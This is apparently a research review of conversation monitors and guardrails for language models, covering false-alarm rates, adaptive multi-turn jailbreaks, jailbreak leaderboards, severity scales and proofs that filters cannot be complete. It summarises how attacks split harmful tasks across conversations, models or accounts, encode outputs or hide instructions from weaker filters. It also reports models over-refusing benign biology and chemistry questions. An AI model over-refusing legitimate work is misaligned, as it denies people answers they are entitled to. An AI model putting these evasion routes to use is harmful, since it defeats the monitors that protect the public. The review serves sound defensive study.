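Across two studies, PolyGuard raised false alarms on 0.55% of Alpaca prompts, 3.82% of XSTest, 8.72% of OR-Bench, 9.1% of the safe prompts in Wu and colleagues' benchmark and 14.98% of WildChat. Comparing its Alpaca result with another model's WildChat result would therefore mostly show the difference between the datasets. (The studies list the model at 7 and 8 billion parameters, but both describe a version built on Qwen.)

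The models' ranking can also change between tests with a similar purpose. XSTest and OR-Bench both contain harmless prompts that sound alarming. On XSTest, WildGuard flagged 1.07% of prompts and YuFeng-XGuard flagged 7.65%, but on OR-Bench, WildGuard flagged 8.64% and YuFeng-XGuard flagged 0.30%. Neither result is enough to show that one model is less prone to false alarms in general.

The same method can produce very different figures on the same benchmark. GradSafe flagged 5.93% of OR-Bench prompts in the Alibaba team's test and 0.2% in Min and colleagues' test. One team calculated gradients with Llama 2 7B and the other with Llama 3 8B, and Min and colleagues used a sample of 1,000 prompts.

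The size of a test also limits how low a false-alarm rate it can confirm. JBShield flagged none of the 1,000 OR-Bench prompts, but a detector with a true rate of 0.3% would have about a 5% chance of the same result. That rate would produce about 3,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations. To confirm a rate near 0.05%, an operator would need about 20,000 harmless examples to expect ten false alarms.

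Studies also measure false alarms per prompt, per answer or per conversation, so their rates have different denominators. On the same XSTest and OR-Bench material, Qwen3Guard flagged an average of 10.29% of prompts but only 1.63% of answers. An output filter may therefore interrupt fewer harmless users than an input filter built on the same model, though it acts later. For a useful comparison, an operator would run all the candidates on one sample of its own traffic, at thresholds that give them the same recall on the same attacks.

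### Who gets interrupted?

People in biology, medicine and computer security routinely ask about things that can hurt someone. A nurse may ask about a drug's normal dose, then dangerous combinations, then the signs of an overdose. A security engineer may ask how a break-in works before asking how to prevent it. A novelist may ask about a crime to make a character convincing. Their questions often become more specific as they work, as do the questions in an escalation attack. A monitor that steps in early, as TurnGate often did, is therefore most likely to stop these users by mistake.

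An average over all traffic can hide high false-alarm rates in particular fields. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers raised refusals on its chat service by only 0.38 percentage points but wrongly flagged 26% of graduate-level chemistry questions. Some models may wrongly refuse biologists even more often. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of how chat models respond to biological research prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 55 of 60 requests (91.7%) in the benign category, which consisted of 12 prompts sent five times each. The published 95% confidence interval is 82% to 96%, but the real uncertainty is larger because repeats of the same prompt are not independent.

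These were refusals by a chat model, not flags from a conversation monitor, and refusal rates varied widely between models. Across 180 answers that also covered borderline requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.6%, Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% and DeepSeek R1 refused none. A lower rate isn't necessarily better, because a developer might want its model to refuse some of the requests outside the benign category. Framing also had a large effect. Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6% under the standard framing and 86.7% under one alternative. A biologist's chance of getting an answer may therefore depend heavily on how the question is framed, even if the research is the same.

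Individual errors suggest similar problems elsewhere. Wu and colleagues describe a case in which gpt-oss-safeguard treated a general overview of investment products as unqualified financial advice. In another case, the same model missed sexual content because it treated the fictional, comic frame as harmless. Both kinds of error matter for fiction, because a guard model that makes allowances for stories raises fewer false alarms on novelists' work but is also easier to fool with a role-play frame.

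The guard models' false-positive rates above are not specific to doctors, security professionals or writers. To measure rates for these groups, researchers would need to recruit such users or collect their questions, and have people who know the field decide which questions are harmless. XSTest and OR-Bench are poor substitutes because they use single prompts that sound harmful. A nurse's question about an overdose may contain few alarming words, and its meaning may depend on what she asked before.

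#### Harmless conversations with many turns

Developers have tested far more multi-turn attacks than harmless multi-turn conversations with specialists. The two multi-turn safety collections Kim reviews, SafeDialBench (4,053 dialogues) and CoSafe, centre on attacks. For excessive refusals, he cites XSTest, which contains only single messages.

Some researchers have tested for false alarms on harmless conversations they assembled themselves. Hu and colleagues' classifier flagged 2.8% of a mixture of real and machine-written dialogues, while TurnGate blocked 16.6% of machine-generated conversations on technical subjects. TurnGate's test set was deliberately harder, so the two figures can't be used to rank the monitors.

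For their ShareGPT test, Mishra and colleagues kept only conversations with two to 16 user messages and removed any that contained words known to signal unsafe content. Removing these conversations reduces the risk of counting a real attack as harmless, but it also excludes many of the conversations most likely to cause a false alarm, such as a toxicologist's questions about poisons. On the remaining chats, their basic network had a false-positive rate of 20%, which fell to 11.6% when they used a threshold from the first version of their test set.

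None of Hu et al., Shen et al. or Mishra et al. used a set of long, real conversations, judged harmless by experts in the field, in which the users were specialists. Without such a set, an operator can't tell whether a false-alarm rate of 3% means that everyone is interrupted occasionally or that people in a small profession can't use the service.

### Responses that cost less than a block

An operator can reduce the harm from false alarms by changing what happens after a flag, even if the detector stays the same. A false alarm that ends the conversation cuts off an innocent user, but if the flag leads to another check instead, the user may notice only a short delay.

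The Alibaba team tested a second check on PGuard, sending flagged answers to a separate, larger guard model that reasons in writing before it decides. PGuard flagged 0.215% of the answers on Alpaca, so the larger model had to review only about one in 465. It cleared about three quarters of those, which left 16 answers (0.056%) blocked.

If a second check also removed three quarters of the 40,000 false alarms in the first example, about 10,000 would remain. That would still be more than 100 false alarms for each attack caught, even if the check never cleared an attack by mistake. Different classifiers often flag the same text, so the second check is not independent of the first. On a set of jailbreaks, the second model raised PGuard's average score from 95.16 to 96.72, and the whole gain came from fewer false alarms.

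The second check can be an explicit argument for each side. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), Islam, Alam and Surdeanu describe a guard model that writes the strongest harmless and strongest harmful readings of a prompt, then compares them. They argue that settling on one reading too early causes both false refusals and missed harm. For the same reason, Miah and colleagues trained their chat model to weigh two readings.

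Writing out the arguments takes time. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), Islam and colleagues replaced them with 32 special tokens that the model processes in one pass. The new version was 19.4 times faster on single prompts and 10.9 times faster in batches of 50. When the researchers trained both versions on one collection and tested them on another, the fast version's F1 score was only slightly lower, at 82.9% compared with 84.2%. But similar F1 scores don't guarantee similar false-positive rates.

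An operator could also pass a flagged conversation to a less capable model. The innocent user would still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one. How much protection this gives depends on the task. A weak model may be unable to fill the gaps in a plan for a chemical weapon, but almost any model can shorten the phishing email in the bank example. Specialists would lose the most from the switch, because their hard questions need the stronger model.

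People can also review flagged conversations, though Min and colleagues note that an operator loses this fallback when conversations are encrypted. The base rate determines whether review is practical. If a reviewer needs two minutes per conversation, the 40,000 alarms at a 4% false-positive rate take more than 1,300 hours, and the roughly 590 alarms at 0.05% take about 20. A review hours later can restore a wrongly suspended account, but it can't help a user who needed the answer immediately. Reviewers also end up reading thousands of private conversations by people who did nothing wrong.

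Reviewers could work faster if the detector marked the passage that caused the alarm, and Islam and colleagues' guard models produce such evidence phrases. Wu and colleagues tested three other families of guard model by measuring how much the words in each model's explanation overlapped with the benchmark's evidence, most of which other language models had selected. The best score for prompts was 11.7%, so a reviewer would usually have to read the conversation anyway.

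## How do the defences fare against attackers who adapt?

Researchers often test defences on a fixed set of recorded attacks, which makes comparison fair because every defence receives the same text. But a real attacker who gets a refusal can reword the request, try another route or start again. If a defence stops 95% of attempts, an attacker who makes 20 independent ones has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A model that has refused a request will often refuse it again, which lowers that chance, but an attacker who learns from each refusal raises it.

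*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li) presents 21 test scenarios in which an attacking language model reads the defender's earlier responses and changes its approach each round. The attacker succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on its first turn, when it had no responses to adapt to, so a test limited to that turn would have recorded almost no failures.

Cisco tested the same models with single-message and multi-turn attacks. The success rate rose from 2.19% with single messages to 11.16% with multi-turn attacks for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports that the rate rose from about 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro but fell for all three of Amazon's Nova models. One of them, Nova 2 Lite, had the lowest multi-turn rate in the study, at about 8%. A single-message score can therefore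 understate or overstate a model's vulnerability to multi-turn attacks. Cisco sells security products and has an interest in the subject, though the Nova results don't obviously serve that interest.

Attackers can also adapt to what they know about a defence, as they did with perplexity filters. Most of the tests below let the attacker react only to the answers it receives, which is easier to defend against.

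### Guardrails that read the session

In their 2025 survey, Wang and colleagues tested whether guardrails that read the conversation, including the model's answers, stop multi-turn attacks. They protected Llama 3 8B with each guardrail in turn and ran two attacks. ActorAttack consisted of 600 prompts written in advance, so every guardrail received the same input. X-Teaming used several language models to plan an attack and revise it as they went, with new messages each time, and covered 100 harmful goals. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

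The table shows the attack success rate in per cent. The researchers class three of the guardrails, Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner, as reading the session. GradientCuff examines the model's gradients.

| Guardrail | ActorAttack (fixed) | X-Teaming (adaptive) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7 | 91 |
| Llama Guard | 22.3 | 96 |
| WildGuard | 14.8 | 95 |
| GuardReasoner | 10.7 | 95 |
| GradientCuff | 11.8 | 64 |

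GuardReasoner, which reasons in writing before it decides, stopped about half of the fixed attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but made no measurable difference against X-Teaming. The slightly higher attack success rates with a guardrail than without one are probably due to chance, since each figure comes from a fresh run of the attack on 100 goals. GradientCuff did better than the others, but it flagged 8.3% of general instructions from AlpacaEval, the highest rate in the study.

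The two attacks differ in more than their ability to adapt, so the rise from 22.7% to 91% without a guardrail doesn't measure the effect of adapting alone. It is safer to compare each guardrail with the undefended model under the same attack. In that comparison, all three session-level guardrails lost their benefit against the adaptive attack. The target model and guardrails are small and old by current standards.

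An average can hide this failure. A version of GuardReasoner that checks only the input had the lowest average attack success rate of the 13 guardrail set-ups in the study, 13.5% over nine attacks. It let through 92% of X-Teaming attacks but an average of only 3.7% across the other eight. An operator who relied on the overall average would expect too few successful attacks from X-Teaming and too many from the others.

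### Ten defences against five adaptive attacks

Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison in *D-Judge*, with a stronger target, GPT-4o. They used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench and five multi-turn attacks that all revise their messages in response to GPT-4o's answers. The table gives success rates in per cent for two of the attacks and the average for all five. The last row is the researchers' own defence.

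| Defence | What it does | Crescendo | X-Teaming | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 81.8 | 73.0 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Labels prompts and answers | 54.7 | 58.0 | 40.4 |
| WildGuard | Labels prompts and answers | 63.5 | 59.5 | 46.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Labels prompts and answers | 71.1 | 62.4 | 48.1 |
| Neural Barrier Function | Follows the dialogue and blocks moves towards unsafe states | 75.5 | 64.8 | 50.2 |
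| Temporal Context Awareness | Adds up risk across turns | 76.1 | 67.7 | 54.2 |
| Backtranslation | Reconstructs a prompt from the answer and checks whether the model refuses it | 61.2 | 59.1 | 44.6 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the prompt | 79.9 | 70.4 | 54.6 |
| SmoothLLM | Alters characters and takes a vote | 73.6 | 72.2 | 55.2 |
| Aligner | Edits answers to make them less harmful | 68.6 | 63.2 | 47.3 |
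| ProAct | Changes answers so that the attacking program stops early | 72.9 | 43.0 | 42.4 |
| D-Judge | Rewrites answers to mislead the attacker's scoring model | 12.0 | 17.0 | 8.6 |

The best guard model, Qwen3Guard, lowered the average attack success rate from 58.3% to 40.4%, so more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked still did. The two detectors that follow the whole dialogue, Neural Barrier Function and Temporal Context Awareness, did worse than all three guard models, which Gong and colleagues classify as judging one turn at a time. This fits earlier evidence that access to the conversation history helps little unless the classifier has learned what to look for in it.

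Gong and colleagues ran each of the ten existing defences with its original settings, and the comparison doesn't include their false-positive rates. Small differences between the defences' averages are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another. It is more informative that none of the ten brought the average below 40%.

### Misleading the attacker's judge

An automated multi-turn attack usually needs a second language model, the judge, to tell it how well it is doing. After each answer *i*, the judge gives a harmfulness score *s*ᵢ. In the attacks that Gong and colleagues studied, the program moves on to the next turn if

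*s*ᵢ > max(*s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ₋₁)

that is, if the new answer scores higher than every earlier one. Otherwise it revises the message and tries again, up to a limit. When the judge gives the top score, the program counts the attack as a success.

When a defence blocks an answer, the attacker learns that the last message failed and can use that information. In D-Judge, a small language model instead rewrites every answer before it leaves the service, keeping the meaning but changing the wording so that the attacker's judge will probably score it wrongly. Suppose the answers in a successful attack would normally score 1, 2, 3 and 5 on a five-point scale. If a rewrite raises the harmless first answer's score to 4, the attacker's program will treat the later answer that scores 3 as a step backwards and discard the message that produced it.

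To train the rewriter, the researchers took 17,988 moderately harmful answers and had a language model write five more alarming and five milder versions of each. Llama Guard estimated the probability that each version was unsafe. A second model checked whether the original and the new version each implied the other, and the researchers kept only pairs that passed. In one example, rewriting an answer about copyright infringement raised its estimated probability of being unsafe from 0.47 to more than 0.99 and its score from a judge from 3 to 4 out of 5, although the facts were the same.

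The rewriter, built on Qwen3 4B, first learned to turn milder versions into more alarming ones, then trained on pairs ranked by how unsafe they appeared. Rankings depend less on one judge's scale, which matters because the defender doesn't know which judge an attacker will use. In use, the software repeats the meaning check on every rewrite and tries up to five times if one fails.

#### How far the result carries

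D-Judge cut the average success rate to 8.6%, far below anything else in the comparison. But the test favoured D-Judge, because Gong and colleagues rebuilt the five attacks from common parts and used judge scores to guide them all, and D-Judge works by distorting those scores. Some of the benefit also came from attacks that stopped too soon because the judge wrongly scored them as complete successes. When the researchers removed this effect for X-Teaming, its success rate rose from 17.0% to 30.8%. They did not report the same test for the other four attacks, so the 8.6% average may also be too low.

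The measured effect also depends on the judge. On a four-point scale, the defence cut X-Teaming's success from 51.6% to 6.4% when GPT-4o was the judge, but only from 65.2% to 34.8% when the newer GPT-5.4 was. Telling the judge that answers might have been rewritten made little difference, and success stayed at 17.0%. The defence also protected other models, cutting X-Teaming's success from 88.6% to 20.1% on Llama 3.3 70B and from 60.4% to 7.6% on Gemini 3 Flash.

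D-Judge can run alongside other defences. On Llama 3 8B, the five attacks succeeded 45.6% of the time on average without protection, 17.0% with circuit breakers, 10.7% with D-Judge and 3.0% with both. Circuit breakers let through 18.9% of Crescendo attacks in this test and 54.2% in Bullwinkel and colleagues' test, so implementations of the same attack can evidently differ greatly in strength.

Gong and colleagues say that D-Judge is unlikely to work against someone who prepares an attack on another model and sends it without needing feedback, which is the main limit of its design. It should also work less well against a person who reads the answers, since people can tell harmful text from harmless text whatever its tone, but the team tested only automated attackers. Because D-Judge's rewrite keeps the meaning, it doesn't remove harmful content from an answer.

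#### What harmless users lose

D-Judge rewrites answers for every user, so it has no false-positive rate in the usual sense, but everyone gets slightly worse answers. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations out of 10, the average fell from 8.99 to 8.34. Scores fell from 9.95 to 8.65 in the humanities and from 9.65 to 8.25 for writing tasks, but did not fall for coding. D-Judge was trained to mislead language models of the kind that does this grading, so these figures may exaggerate the loss. On IFEval, which checks whether answers follow precise instructions, the share of prompts with every instruction met stayed at 77%. With Aligner, the other rewriting defence in that test, it fell to 39%.

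Neither benchmark measures tone, which is what the rewriter changes. A nurse who asks about an overdose might get the right facts in the style of an instruction, without the cautious phrasing. In a check of 100 rewrites from the training data, people agreed with 90% of the cases that the software had classified as leaving the practical information unchanged. By that measure, about one in ten accepted rewrites added or lost practical information.

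Rewriting would also delay a 300-token answer by about 2.4 seconds in ordinary conversations, because the rewriter takes 5.4 milliseconds per token and makes 1.5 attempts on average.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, tested the safeguards on four leading models in July 2026. Unlike those of Gong and colleagues, its attacks did not adapt to the models' answers. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. They ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts against each model. The requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

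They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these five domains. The cost in the table is an estimate of what an attacker with FAR.AI's software would spend on random search before finding a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated search cost |
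|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

There were 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini. More than three quarters of the expert combinations worked on Grok, compared with about one in 16 of the random ones. Expertise mostly made attacks stronger where random search had already found weaknesses. Across the two models and five domains, the success rates of the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.93. A developer could therefore find many of its models' weak points with cheap automated tests.

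A newer model is not always better protected. Expert combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains the number was similar or higher on Grok 4.5.

#### How much of it was multi-turn?

Six of the 67 techniques send a follow-up message after the model answers, but its text is fixed in advance. The researchers left out what they call dynamic attacks, which search repeatedly for a version that works on a particular model, because these tend to be more complex and expensive, but they plan to add them to later editions. Many of the other 61 techniques rely on context, such as role-play frames or invented earlier dialogue. The leaderboard therefore provides a good deal of evidence about context packed into a prepared prompt, but very little about gradual escalation, where each message depends on the model's last answer.

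The zeros also don't rule out undiscovered jailbreaks. As with JBShield's clean record on 1,000 harmless prompts, a sample of this size could miss a true rate of 0.3%. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so if the sample represented them evenly, there could be some 300,000 universal jailbreaks even though the random test found none. An attacker would need patience or luck to find one, hence the estimated cost of more than $14,000. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's own summary, warns that the result does not certify safety and that the headline costs assume a low-effort attacker.

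Still, all four models faced the same kinds of attack, and the gap between 448 and zero is too wide to be chance. FAR.AI credits layered defences that screen inputs, reasoning and outputs. That is plausible, but an outside test can't separate the effect of the filters from that of the model's own training. The count also gives every universal jailbreak equal weight, regardless of how much the answers would have helped an attacker. A month earlier, a dispute over one of the two models that withstood the attacks had centred on how much such answers would help.

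### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5, the US Department of Commerce placed both under export controls. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reported that the order barred foreign nationals from using them. It applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

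Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It reviewed a demonstration in which the model identified a small number of minor, already known software vulnerabilities. The request resembled the routine work security teams do to fix software, and Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a bypass.

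Anthropic called the bypass narrow rather than universal and said that testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours. It said that perfect resistance is probably impossible for any developer at present and that someone would eventually find universal jailbreaks. It said it aimed to keep bypasses narrow or very expensive and to detect successful ones quickly, and it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days for this purpose. Anthropic argued that no developer could release a new model under the standard applied to Fable 5.

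Some outside experts also objected to the order. According to the law firm Steptoe, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the blanket restriction "highly questionable", and security leaders headed by Alex Stamos argued in an open letter that the controls took the best models away from defenders. The government's technical case is much harder to assess, because most public information about the bypass comes from Anthropic, which had a large commercial interest in describing it as minor.

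In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Davies reported that testers had broken every system they tried, although the time needed for some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Blocking every jailbreak is therefore an unrealistic condition for release, but narrow jailbreaks may still do harm. Someone who splits a task into smaller questions may need only a few narrow answers, and could look for a separate bypass for each. How much this matters depends on whether the operator notices the repeated attempts, and outsiders can't check Anthropic's monitoring.

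#### The return

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access resumed on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had trained a new filter to block requests like the one in the demonstration. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that the filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often. This is hard to avoid when the request to be blocked looks like routine maintenance. The safeguards sort cyber requests into those to allow, those to monitor and those to block, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (2026).

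Defenders can adapt too. Anthropic answered a reported bypass with a new filter in less than three weeks, though the filter also affected programmers who had done nothing wrong. FAR.AI ran its tests about two weeks after Fable 5 returned, so its result for that model applies to the version with the wider safeguards, not the one the government restricted.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

The two sides had no common scale for deciding whether the bypass mattered. Anthropic published a draft scale in July, arguing that developers and governments needed consistent terms for the risk each jailbreak poses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Anthropic had worked on the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and the work included a standard definition of a universal jailbreak.

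The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has since proposed a similar scale for the whole industry. The scale covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and resembles CVSS, which security teams use to score software flaws. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, assessors give a jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3. The first two in the table measure severity, and the other two measure likelihood.

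| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No help beyond what existing models and tools offer | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can use it to run an automated task |
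| Ease of discovery | Requires great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most because it sets a floor and a ceiling for the rest. A jailbreak that anyone can look up would still rate low if it gave the attacker nothing that other tools don't already provide. Developers should still deal with a flaw that scores zero, but through ordinary security practice.

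If Anthropic's account is right, the Fable 5 bypass would score 0 for capability gain, since other models found the same vulnerabilities. The score would be higher if officials had evidence that the bypass allowed more than that. Either way, the dispute would be over what an attacker can do only with the jailbreak, which both sides could test.

Some multi-turn attacks would also score lower on the scale than their success rates might suggest. An escalation that needs an expert to steer every message scores 0 for ease of deployment, but software that runs the same escalation for a novice could score 3. FAR.AI's figures mainly concern ease of discovery. A universal jailbreak that costs $58 to find is easier to discover than one that costs more than $14,000, but neither price measures how much an attacker gains.

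The baseline for capability gain moves as other models and tools improve. This keeps the scale up to date, but it makes a jailbreak's rating depend on other companies' safeguards. If a poorly protected rival model will do the same task, a jailbreak of a better-protected model gets a lower rating, even though it works as well as before. Two developers could each cite the other's weak safeguards as a reason to treat their own as a minor problem.

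The scale also does not specify who assigns the scores. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper argues that AI companies have an incentive to play down the jailbreaks that outsiders report, and that confidentiality agreements can stop those outsiders from publishing. Developers are also best placed to compare a jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards, as a capability-gain score of 3 requires. The Forum is accepting comments on the draft until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

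## What can a conversation monitor not see?

In most of the tests so far, the monitor received the decisive text but misclassified it. Developers can reduce such errors by changing the training data, the classifier or what it checks for. For example, Pramod and colleagues also tested monitors on prompt injection, an attack in which a harmful instruction reaches an agent through a tool result such as an email. Monitors that checked the conversation for harmful content had an AUROC of 0.52, close to guessing, while monitors that checked the agent's actions reached 0.99.

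Improving the monitor doesn't help when the evidence is outside its input. If three people each ask one harmless question and pool the answers in a private group chat, even a perfect classifier will label all three conversations harmless.

### Can any filter be complete?

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that no filter that judges meaning can block everything it should. It describes a filter as a function that passes a text if it belongs to a permitted set *P* and otherwise replaces it, for example with a refusal.

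Glukhov and colleagues base one of their arguments on Rice's theorem, from 1953, which states that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. It follows that no filter can correctly sort every program into malware and harmless software. The proof applies to Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real computers or to texts of limited length. The theorem also rules out only a perfect filter, and antivirus programs, which are subject to the same limit, still catch a lot of malware.

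Their argument about codes does cover texts of limited length. Suppose a user can get the model to encode its answer with any reversible code *g*, and the filter has no record of which codes the user can reverse. If a text *x* is forbidden, *g*(*x*) must be forbidden too, because the user can recover *x* from it. But for any harmless-looking text, there is some code that turns a forbidden text into it. A filter that has to exclude this possibility must block the harmless-looking text as well, so

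*P* = ∅ or *P* = Σⁿ

where Σⁿ is the set of all texts of up to *n* tokens. The filter must block everything or nothing.

The proof assumes that the model can apply any code without mistakes and that the filter reads only the output. Glukhov and colleagues say the strict result would not apply to a filter that reads inputs and outputs together, as an exchange classifier does. The proof also assumes that a filter should block any output that could encode harmful content. A soup recipe could be a coded weapons manual, but only under a code built by someone who had both texts, and so already had the manual. An attacker without the manual needs a general-purpose code, whose output often looks odd enough for a filter to notice.

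The most practically important argument concerns "mosaic prompts", in which a user who knows how the parts of something forbidden fit together requests each part in a separate conversation. Ransomware, for instance, encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, but honest programmers also need code that encrypts files. A filter can check each part, but it has no access to the plan for combining them. Glukhov and colleagues note that Isaac Asimov described a similar loophole in his fictional laws of robotics, where several robots together poison someone by each performing a step that seems innocent.

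This attack requires the user to know the plan and which parts to ask for. For example, a user could get any forbidden text from any useful model by requesting it one letter at a time, but would need to have the text already to know which letters to request and in what order.

In the most extreme version, even a service that allows only two different answers can leak a forbidden text one bit at a time. This works only if the model calculates every bit correctly and no input filter blocks the requests. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 conversations. Limiting the answers therefore doesn't guarantee that the text stays secret, but an attacker who needs 8,000 correct answers instead of one may well give up.

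#### Filters with less computing power than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) later drew on cryptography to prove, in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, that for some possible language models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The proof hides a harmful instruction in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a fixed amount of computation to solve. One such puzzle requires repeatedly squaring a number and keeping only the remainder after division by *N*, the product of two large primes. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra computers don't speed it up. If solving the puzzle takes a million steps and the filter has time for a thousand, the model can recover the instruction, but the filter can't recover it or even detect that the prompt contains a puzzle.

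The result depends on the cryptographic assumption that such puzzles exist, and it concerns a model constructed for the proof. Ball and colleagues concede that this model may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before. They cite a 2016 attack in which more than $60 million was stolen through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had seemed a theoretical edge case. That is a good reason to take such results seriously, but it doesn't show that ordinary chat models have this weakness.

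Another of their theorems covers output filters, including ones with more computing time than the model. It applies when harm is hard to recognise, as with a complex business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. An output filter is easy to build when the answer is plainly harmful. In the puzzle example, the model would eventually have to write out an answer, which a classifier could read.

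Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to a model's internals cannot make it safe. Their proofs show that such filters cannot guarantee safety, but some filters still stop most attacks when tested. The proofs don't cover probes, which read those internals.

### Harmful work split between models and accounts

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that attackers could exploit the gap between systems without jailbreaking any of them. The attack gave the difficult but harmless part of a task to a strong model and the easy but harmful part to a weaker one with fewer safeguards. In one test, the goal was to produce working code with a deliberate security flaw for 100 programming questions, with three possible flaws each. Alone, Claude 3 Opus never produced such code and Llama 2 70B did so at most about 3% of the time,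 but together they succeeded 43% of the time.

Claude received only ordinary programming requests, so even a flawless monitor on Claude would have had nothing to flag. The size of the gain varied with the weak model. Mistral 7B, for example, succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Claude. GPT-4 graded all the code, though Jones and colleagues said that security professionals would have been better judges.

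Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested the same idea on harder questions. They generated 4,800 candidates and kept 50 in biology that well-protected models refused and weak models got wrong. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly. When a weak model split each question into milder ones and combined GPT-5's answers, the figure rose to 50.6%. The questions were multiple choice, so some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

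#### Following one account

A provider can look for such patterns across all of a user's conversations. In the 2025 study, Brown and colleagues tested a buffer that stores up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts. With every new prompt, they ran a classifier on the buffer to check whether the user seemed harmful. The buffer raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a version of Llama Guard 3 trained on the attacks.

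If a monitor keeps only the latest prompts, an attacker can push out the incriminating ones by asking enough harmless questions. A buffer that keeps the most suspicious prompts avoids this, but a large number of harmless queries still considerably raised the false-positive rate of every classifier tested.

#### Looking for related requests across accounts

The buffer also depends on the attacker keeping one account. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built an attack that is not confined to one account. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, solved none of a set of difficult security exercises alone, but it solved 37% to 40% of them by directing GPT-5.2 agents, each given a narrow task that sounded like ordinary engineering. A standard monitor caught this attack about a fifth as often as earlier agent attacks.

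One defence gives each request a suspicion score, converts it into a list of numbers that represents its content, and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. If the request looks suspicious by itself, or its group has accumulated enough suspicious material, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse the newest one. Only about 1% of traffic has a noticeable delay.

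The table shows the results for two amounts of harmless traffic. A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.4% to 3.1% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
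| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Even with 100 harmless conversations for every attack, attacks are far more common than an operator would expect in normal use. A false-positive rate of 1.47% would interrupt about 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations. The monitor's advantage also narrows as harmless traffic grows, because a few related requests become harder to find.

Six testers with full access to the monitor attacked it for two months. They found ways to spread one attack across several clusters, and the researchers changed the method in response. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it was not designed to catch, because testers reused variants of the same attack in different accounts. Clustering can therefore help even when no one has split up a task. But Brown and colleagues say that an attacker who works hard to disguise the pieces can still get through.

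### What if honest users ask the same questions?

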